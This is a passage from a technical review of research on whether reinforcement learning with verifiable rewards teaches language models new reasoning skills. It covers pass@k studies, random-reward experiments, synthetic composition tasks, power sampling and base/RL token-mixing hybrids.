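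The same paper found that RLVR had very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. Performance on some improved several-fold, but on a minority the trained model settled on a wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses mainly to borderline problems, where training can settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct one appears among the rollouts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable within that limit. The total number solved can therefore fall even when the trained model solves some problems that the base model did not.

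The losses may also depend on the algorithm. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) steer training towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on the reward. They report better pass@256 with no loss of single-attempt accuracy.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

The broadest comparison so far comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, and covers 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them started from models that could already write long chains of thought, so the results are about what RL adds to a reasoning model rather than to a base model. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem and split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

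- Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once an answer is finished.
- Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, finishing added an average of 1.7 percentage points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics tests. With only eight attempts per problem, RL models may solve many problems that their starting models missed through bad luck. Subtracting the starting models' own lucky successes removes most of this effect.

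Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, by drawing more samples and reading the solutions. After these checks, only five still counted as solved by the RL model alone. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts.

Another check looked for the step that made an RL model's solution right where the starting model's was wrong. All 26 decisive steps appeared in the starting model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model took the step in wrong attempts but failed to carry it through. This fits better with RL improving how the model executes methods than with it discovering new ones.

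Token limits can make this kind of improvement look like new knowledge. When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the combined change in finishing and reliability. On problems where an RL model had improved on its starting model at 4,000 tokens, the RL model scored 68 percent and the starting model 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting model scored 80 percent on the same problems.

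The largest models that Yue, Wen and Yang each tested had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size, so their results may not hold for the strongest systems.

### Training for longer

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments may have been too short and too focused on one subject for RL to produce anything new. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) credits ProRL with showing that reasoning can keep improving over thousands of training steps. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers reported new reasoning patterns but also some losses in pass@k.

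*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared the ProRL model with its starting model on puzzles such as graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. It used up to 8,192 attempts.

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 14.0 | 100 |
| Graph colouring | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 1 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
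| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 1 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 8,192 | 33.2 | 47.5 |

Given thousands of attempts, ProRL's starting model could solve about nine in ten of the 20-point puzzles, although ProRL's skill at them looks entirely new when only one attempt is allowed. Boxnet is better evidence that ProRL can solve more problems, since ProRL still led its starting model by 14 percentage points at 8,192 attempts. On some other tasks, ProRL solved fewer problems than its starting model when both had many attempts.

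Results on competition mathematics were less encouraging. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected 181 problems that at least one of a set of base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that none of the models solved. RL models, including the ProRL model, didn't substantially extend what their base models could solve.

More training steps also eventually stop helping. *BroRL* (2025) found that ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. Continuing with 16 rollouts raised its average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02, while switching to 512 raised it to 62.85 in 134 steps. If a solution has a 1 percent chance of appearing per attempt, 16 rollouts will usually miss it, but 512 have a 99 percent chance of including it. More rollouts can therefore reinforce rarer solutions, although the gain here was small.

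### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out what a model can already do, a poor reward might work almost as well as a correct one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500 before training. Rewarding right answers raised that by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and giving each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at random raised it by 21.4.

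Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell when the models were rewarded randomly or for wrong answers. The OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for right answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved when rewarded for wrong answers but benefited less consistently from random rewards.

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any consistent direction in training must come from something else. Shao and colleagues point to the clip term in GRPO. With ε = 0.2, the clip limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token at 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 never can, because its limit would be 1.08 and probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases for rare tokens but not for very common ones, so random updates can strengthen outputs the model already favors. *Exploration vs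 Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its reasoning as Python code, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and answers without it 28.0 percent. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 percent. But if the two success rates had stayed the same, even using code in every answer would have raised accuracy only to 60.9 percent, so the increased use of code alone accounts for at most about 11 points of the 21-point gain in accuracy.

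Part of the gain probably came from a baseline score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several RL papers, including this one, for comparing trained models with understated baselines. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, estimates that a fairer baseline would cut the gain from random rewards to about 5 points and the gain from correct rewards to about 15.

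Memorisation may also contribute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards can make Qwen models recall answers they had memorised from leaked test questions. On AIME 2025, whose questions were too new for the models to have seen, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. A large gain on a Qwen model is therefore poor evidence that RL taught it anything new, but the results for Llama and OLMo suggest that correct rewards do more than amplify habits the models already had.

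### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues developed a curriculum for problems that provide no training signal because every attempt fails. They tested it on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

Plain RLVR changed pass@256 only slightly on average, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. So even without a teacher, RLVR does not always narrow the set of problems a model can solve.

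In 538 cases across the five models, a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before. This fits what the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the current consensus, that RL sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

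The reward alone did not produce the gain, because in each of three rounds the models first learned from 20 to 43 solutions written by a stronger model. So few solutions can't have covered much mathematics, but they may have taught the models to work more carefully, since the stronger model was instructed to include a check halfway through and a second approach. Cai and colleagues did not test training on these solutions without RL, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

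Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge proofs, solved only 16.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length could explain this, but Cai and colleagues don't report one. If there was one, the models may have initially failed some of the newly solved problems only because they reached the limit before finishing.

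## Can reinforcement learning teach skills the base model lacks?

Testing whether RL has taught a model something new requires knowing what the model could do before. This is difficult with public mathematics and programming tests because outsiders rarely know what the pretraining text contained. If a base model matches its RLVR version when given many attempts, RL may be unable to teach new skills, or pretraining may already have covered the skills the test needs. Public tests also mix many topics, so the average score can hide a real gain in one skill. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks that let them control what a model has seen. Most of these experiments start from small models that already follow instructions, not from base models.

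### An unfamiliar programming language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. A "puller" removes the first colour and sends the robot down a path that depends on that colour, and a "painter" adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new kinds of puzzle, so no model can have seen either in pretraining. A model may still know similar devices from computer science, such as finite-state machines.

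The main experiment used 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles of one kind, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If all 12,800 attempts on the test puzzles failed, its average success rate was below about 0.02 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

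The researchers first ran GRPO with a reward given only to programs that passed every test case. Almost none did, so the advantages were zero and the model learned nothing. They then tried partial credit. A program that sorts six out of ten robots correctly gets 0.6, so attempts at the same puzzle get different rewards and GRPO can favour the better ones. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs fully correct. The plateau may be due to crude rules, such as rejecting every robot, which also pass some test cases.

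Training worked when it began with a short warm-up that gave partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate jumped, and the trained model solved 100 percent of the test puzzles.

The model still got some feedback during the flat stretch. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so a success rate of 0.5 percent would give about four correct programs per step, and GRPO reinforces such rare successes strongly. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term from earlier work on networks that memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule.

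The warm-up doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder kind of puzzle, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

Easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but only if they require similar ideas. The researchers trained one copy of the model on puzzles about matching colour patterns and another on puzzles of about equal difficulty that treat the colours as binary digits. When both copies were then trained on the original puzzles, the one that had practised patterns solved nearly all of them, while the other's score stayed low.

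This is strong evidence that RL can take a model from almost never solving a type of problem to solving it every time.

### Recombining skills and finding new strategies

Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment with the same starting model to see how far learned skills carry over. The model had to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside polygons and give their exact positions at a certain time. Each of the 6,000 training problems had one complication, such as gravity, a rotating box or several objects. The starting model solved a few of these, so it needed no warm-up. After about 200 steps, accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70 percent.

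| Test problems | Solved after RL (percent) |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85 |
| Slightly harder | 50–75 |
| Medium | 15–50 |
| Hard | below 10 |
| Two complications combined | 60–70 |
| Qualitatively new motion | near 0 |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before RL, and its training never included them. The last row covers cases such as starting positions from which an object repeats the same path forever. In principle, an exact simulator would handle these like any others, so the programs were probably less general than the results on the combined problems suggest.

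An overlapping team had found much weaker results in mathematics. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on sets of 1,000 problems generated from templates. RL often helped with harder versions of the same problem. On one type of logic puzzle, it raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 at a higher one.

Combining skills was much harder. In one experiment, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. RL did not improve its performance on a task combining the two, finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Most other pairings gained little, even when accuracy on the separate skills had risen sharply. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced those gains.

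After RL, accuracy on problems that required an unfamiliar strategy stayed near zero in most settings. It improved noticeably in only one, by 10 points, and there the model still used the familiar method, which happened to work on the simpler variants. RL can even make a model less flexible. Accuracy on unusual matrix problems fell from 70 to 40 percent, while accuracy on ordinary ones rose by 56 points.

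The models practised the skills separately in both experiments, so the training mix can't explain why they combined them so much better in the bouncing simulations. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine. A program can include one piece of code for gravity and another for a moving box, but the polynomial problem requires seeing that the common factors can be found from the roots.

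### Composing known functions

The simplest way to combine two skills is to use the result of one as the input of the other. If f and g are functions, f(g(x)) means applying g to x and then f to the result. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 25 functions that change strings of characters. One puts each character in angle quotes, and another removes adjacent repeated characters. Removing repeats from "aab" and then adding quotes gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

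The 25 functions had meaningless names such as func_16. The researchers first gave the model the definitions and had it write solutions for single functions. They then removed the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on its correct solutions, so it had to learn what each name meant. In the next stage, they trained it on some of the functions and tested it on new combinations of the others, which it had already learned individually.

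The researchers compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on a model's own correct answers:

| Training in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on problems with pairs of functions raised the share of new four-function test problems solved from 1 to about 15 percent, although the model had never practised with more than two functions.

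Accumulated mistakes can't explain why RL on single functions failed to teach composition. The model trained this way applied a single function correctly about 90 percent of the time, so if errors were independent, it should have applied two in a row correctly 81 percent of the time and three 73 percent. Most wrong answers from the models without RL on pairs ignored the composition or misread its structure. After RL on pairs, the model no longer ignored the composition, and most of its remaining errors came from applying an individual function wrongly.

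Rejection fine-tuning may have done worse because it only makes successful attempts more likely. GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely, including those that leave out one of the functions.

With one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained model when given more attempts, as it did on public tests. With five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at roughly a thousand. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught a new skill, and that earlier work missed such gains because it tested problems that base models could already solve.

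The skill may not have been entirely new. Llama's original training data almost certainly included nested function calls in ordinary code. The first stage then trained it only on single functions, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL could therefore have restored part of an older ability as well as building a new one.

The skill carried over to another task, though. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown arithmetic solved 17 percent of puzzles with three numbers. After RL on the string functions alone, it solved 35 percent. A model that had the same RL but hadn't learned Countdown arithmetic failed completely.

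### When composition does not appear

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its problems use arithmetic on a clock with 11 numbers, each renamed with an arbitrary symbol. In some problems, the model gets a starting number and a series of operations and must find the result. In others, it gets the result and must find the starting number.

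In the composition experiment, each problem chained three to five individual problems, with the answer to one feeding into the next. RL brought large improvements on these chains if SFT had included chains of two, but none if SFT had covered only individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend composition but "does not learn composition from scratch", and they note the tension with Yuan's result.

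Differences in design could explain this. Yuan's model was trained on chains of two functions during RL, whereas Krishnamurthy's went from individual problems straight to chains of at least three. Yuan's model was also about five times larger and could already solve some pairs, so correct composition earned a reward from the start.

The number of possible answers also matters. A random guess on the 11-number clock is right 9 percent of the time. With eight attempts per problem, guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 53 percent of groups, so much of the reward could have gone to lucky guesses. A guess at the output of several string functions is almost never right. Running RL on chains of two without composed examples in SFT would help settle the question, but neither team reports doing this for the clock problems.

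A further experiment showed what RL does when the model knows several strategies. One strategy works forward from the starting number, and the other works backward from the result. SFT used problems with two to five steps and taught either one strategy or a random mix of both. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine steps:

| Strategy in SFT | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
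|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both, at random | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

RL quickly taught the mixed model to use the better strategy for each type of problem. Models that could use only one strategy got better at the problems it suited, if there was room for improvement, but they never learned the other. RL on the shorter problems did not improve either strategy on longer ones.

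### New patterns in Countdown

Composition can mean chaining more steps together or arranging the same number of steps in a new way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested both with Countdown, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) then solved 68 percent of puzzles with five numbers and 41 percent of those with six.

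To test whether the model could learn new arrangements, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including its extensions to four numbers. The model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number version. Before RL, it could write such expressions but hardly ever used them on puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. RL therefore taught it when to use a form it could already write.

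Some arrangements remained difficult. To write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), a model has to commit to "A ÷" before it writes the harder part in brackets. The smallest model was right 61 percent of the time when its answer had this shape, with one number divided by an expression of three. It was right 77 percent of the time when the three-number part came first, and 88 percent when each side had two numbers. The order of difficulty was different with SFT, so Park and colleagues attribute it to RL rather than the task.

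### Practising skills separately or together

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), He, Li and colleagues directly compared separate and combined practice of operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A separate task might be to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A combined task might add two steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

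RL on separate operations improved those operations but brought little or no gain on tasks that combined them, while RL on combined tasks improved both. The pattern held for Qwen3-4B and, in tests that mixed insertions and deletions, for an Olmo and a Llama model. The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, all versions did the individual operations almost perfectly, but the score of the version trained on separate operations soon fell to nearly zero as the combined tasks got longer.

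Part of the reason is that errors build up over many steps. Combined tasks also produce situations that separate practice rarely covers. He and colleagues put both effects into one bound:

chance of failing a combined task ≤ C × error rate on separate tasks

Each situation that can arise has a ratio, which is the average number of times it comes up in a correct solution to a combined task divided by its share of the separate training tasks. C is the largest of these ratios. If the separate tasks cover situations in the same proportions as correct solutions to the combined task, C equals the number of steps, so a 1 percent error rate limits failure on a 20-step task to 20 percent. But if some situation comes up once per combined task and in only 0.5 percent of separate ones, C is at least 200, and the same error rate gives a bound of at least 200 percent, which guarantees nothing.

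Errors don't build up in the opposite direction, from combined tasks to single steps. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that solves 90 percent of combined tasks must get at least 90 percent of first steps right.

The comparison somewhat favours combined practice, because both versions trained for the same number of steps but each combined task practises several operations. More separate practice might have narrowed the gap, though it wouldn't have shown the model how to merge branches. Combined practice helped only modestly on tasks that required skills the model hadn't practised, such as working in several dimensions.

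### Shorter procedures from known steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled pretraining as well by training a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. They then applied RL that rewarded only the final answer. RL first made the individual steps more reliable. The model then began merging several steps into one valid larger step, and reused these shortcuts on other problems. It solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

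Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. The result also depended on pretraining having organised the individual steps into procedures that RL could later shorten.

The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B when it simplified logic circuits. After GRPO, the model needed only 16 attempts to find short, valid solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on a form of problem the model had never had to solve in training. This is some of the best evidence that RL can build procedures the starting model would hardly ever produce, although every part was already familiar to it.

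### How much prior exposure RL needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied pretraining, mid-training and RL separately. Their models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

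In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but never pass@128, which resembles the results on public tests. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model occasionally solved, also raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, by up to 42 percentage points. RL extended the model's ability much less when the training problems were already familiar or, at 17 to 20 operations, far too hard.

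Another experiment tested whether reasoning learned in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, would carry over to another, such as teachers in a school. Pretraining included the full range of problems in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second. RL then drew equally on problems from both settings. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill. At 1 percent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

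The 1 percent threshold applies to these small models and this data and probably isn't a general rule. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, so a rare subject in a real pretraining set might make up far less than 1 percent of the data and still account for more tokens.

Mid-training can supply some of what pretraining left out. Zhang and colleagues started with the model pretrained on problems of up to 10 operations. They divided a fixed amount of computation between next-token training on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations and RL on the same range. On the hardest problems, combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8 percentage points. Using 80 percent of the computation for RL worked well on these problems, while using only 20 percent gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Developers such as those of Olmo already use worked reasoning in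 mid-training, so some apparent gains from RL may depend on that earlier stage.

### Where the studies agree

All of these experiments fit the idea that RL needs a model that already has the component skills. The string-trained model couldn't play Countdown without the arithmetic skills, and Zhang's models couldn't reason about a setting they had barely seen. RL also needs some early reward that favours the right behaviour, which can come from partial credit, problems slightly beyond the model's current ability, or a few composed examples in SFT.

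Models usually get much better at combining skills when they practice on problems that require it, but such practice isn't always necessary. In the bouncing simulations, models combined skills well after practicing them separately. The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches entirely new strategies is much weaker. In *OMEGA*, models failed when the familiar method stopped working, and models that knew only one way to solve the clock problems never discovered the other.

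Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues count a reliable way of combining known functions as one, and by that definition RL clearly can teach new skills, at least to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe longer compositions as an improvement to an existing strategy, in which case these experiments mostly show that RL can greatly extend skills the model already has.

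## What exactly differs between a base model and its reasoning version?

If RL mostly makes good solutions more frequent, better sampling from the base model might achieve the same without any training. Researchers have tried this, and have also compared the word choices, activations and weights of base models with those of their reasoning versions.

### Sharpening without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power distribution. It takes the probability p that the base model gives to a whole response, raises it to a power α, and divides by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

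new probability of a response = p^α / Z

With α = 4, responses with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 get weights of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. The first was 1.3 times as likely as the second and is now 3.2 times as likely. If each of the other responses is very improbable, their probabilities become about 0.76 and 0.24.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's distribution separately, without regard to what follows. Suppose a third response also has a probability of 0.3 and starts with the same word as the second. That shared word has a probability of 0.6, and the first word of the most likely response has a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 1/4 raises each token's probability to the fourth power, so the program picks the shared word 84 percent of the time. The probability of the most likely response falls from 0.4 to 0.16, whereas under the power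 distribution it rises to 0.61.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios. The model writes a draft, and the program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new))

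where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce each version. After ten such rewrites the draft grows by up to 192 tokens, and the process repeats. On MATH-500 this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results came close to those of GRPO:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
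| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

All figures are percentages for a single attempt. Power sampling gained 25.2 points on MATH-500, and low temperature alone gained 19.4. The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics, which may be why it fell behind in programming. Power sampling's largest lead was 60 points on HumanEval, over a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini that GRPO had made worse.

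*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) showed that such samplers do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. As α grows, Karan and Du's sampler accepts almost only rewrites that are more probable, so it works as a search for likely text. A much simpler search runs 16 attempts in parallel at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0 percent of MATH-500, nearly matching a newer power sampler's 70.6 percent, while low temperature alone solved 63.1 percent.

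Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution. The formula for the RLHF optimum makes this possible, because a reward of β(α − 1) ln p turns p × exp(reward/β) into p^α. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.0 percent on GPQA after this training, compared with 35.1 percent with low temperature. But the base version collapsed into overly short answers. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so short responses have an advantage, and raising probabilities to the fourth power greatly increases it. The samplers had avoided this problem because they never got close to the power distribution.

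These criticisms are about why power sampling works. They don't refute the result that a base model's own probabilities can help pick out correct answers on moderately hard tests.

Even that result does not hold on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Power sampling from the base model reached about 10.9 percent, no better than the 11.7 percent the base model scored by always taking its most likely token. The share of responses that ended in repetition roughly doubled, to 13.1 percent.

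Power sampling helped on MATH-500, but across three pairs of models it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the RL gain. Part of the disagreement with Karan and Du arises because Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already gave their baseline some of the benefit of sharpening.

### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang and colleagues then let the RL model make some of the choices. At each position, both models read the same text and rank the possible next tokens. If they agree on the most likely token, the program samples from the base model. If they disagree, it uses the RL model's top choice. Disagreements occurred at about 4 percent of positions, or roughly 250 times per response, and this hybrid solved 18.4 percent of the problems:

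share of the RL gain recovered = (18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5 percent

The 95 percent confidence interval is 77 to 109 percent. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87 to 107 percent of the gain across the three pairs of models.

Since the RL model nearly always starts with "Alright", so did every hybrid response. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this opening contributed and also tried to imitate the later choices with fixed rules:

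| Method | One attempt | At least one of 16 | Share of RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35 |
| Same opening, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51 |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 | 91 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100 |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by rule | 4.5 | 20.8 | below 0 |

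All figures are percentages, and the last column refers to single attempts. One word recovered about a third of the gain, but the choices after it contributed more. Of their contribution, 1.5 points came from using the base model's own top token at uncertain positions instead of sampling, and the other 3.7 points came from replacing that token with the RL model's.

The rule in the last row inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new heading right after a formula, which often interrupted reasoning that was going well. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response. Some of those 282 may have been failing anyway, but the difference suggests that where the word appears matters more than how often.

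Most of the borrowed tokens are ordinary changes of wording and don't look like reasoning. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, such changes made up three quarters of the replacements. Only 2.6 percent were opening words, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re".

### Why so few tokens can matter

One of those problems asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model could find the two families but never gave the right answer in 16 attempts.

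In one hybrid response, after the text reached a total of 118, the base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, while the RL model's was "Wait". The response then checked whether the two families overlapped and subtracted the pair they shared. The base model wrote most of that check. The hybrid solved this problem in 10 of 16 attempts and the RL model in 15.

A borrowed token can have such a large effect because it becomes part of the text that the base model continues. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the RL model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model wrote 96 percent of the hybrid's tokens, but at those positions the two models agreed on the most likely token, so the RL model would mostly have written the same thing. Instruction tuning similarly changes only a small share of tokens.

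Errors at a few decisions also compound, as they do over the steps of a long task, so better choices at those points can raise the final score a great deal. Lowering the temperature makes an error more likely when the most likely token is wrong. If the right token has a probability of 20 percent and its only rival has 80 percent, a temperature of 1/4 cuts the right token's probability to 0.4 percent. Power sampling takes later text into account, but it still favours text that has a high overall probability under the base model, which on a hard problem may be a standard wrong solution.

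The base model's probabilities do indicate where such choices arise. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10 percent of positions where the two models' predictions differed most. In about 95 percent of random pairs of one marked and one unmarked position, the base model's entropy is higher at the marked one. But high entropy doesn't show which continuation leads to the answer.

Even the right choice doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the AIME problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a hybrid response included the assumption that the diagonals lay on the coordinate axes. The RL model then supplied "Wait", and a correct objection to the assumption followed. The rest of the response still used the assumption, and the final answer was wrong.

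### Keeping the base model's variety

The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety than the RL model did. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL model and 61.6 percent for the base model.

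The hybrid's lead over the RL model has a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model has an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points, so it could be due to chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave 61.5 percent, so the benefit depended on combining them within a response. The comparison is based on the number of attempts and doesn't adjust for the extra compute the hybrid needs to run both models for every token.

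This result shows that the RL model's choices where it disagrees with the base model are useful even without the loss of variety that usually accompanies them. It doesn't establish that RL created solutions the base model could never produce.

### Where an opening word gets its effect

In some models, the opening accounts for much more than a third of the gain. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced Olmo 3 7B to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for its RL-Zero version. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72 to 87 percent. RL made these openings much more common, and the probability of Olmo's rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Zhang's experiment used different tests and models, and an opening word probably helps less on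 AIME problems, where more depends on later decisions.

Longer answers don't fully explain the effect. With some other openings, Olmo wrote twice as much as it did with "Okay" but scored lower than it did with no forced opening.

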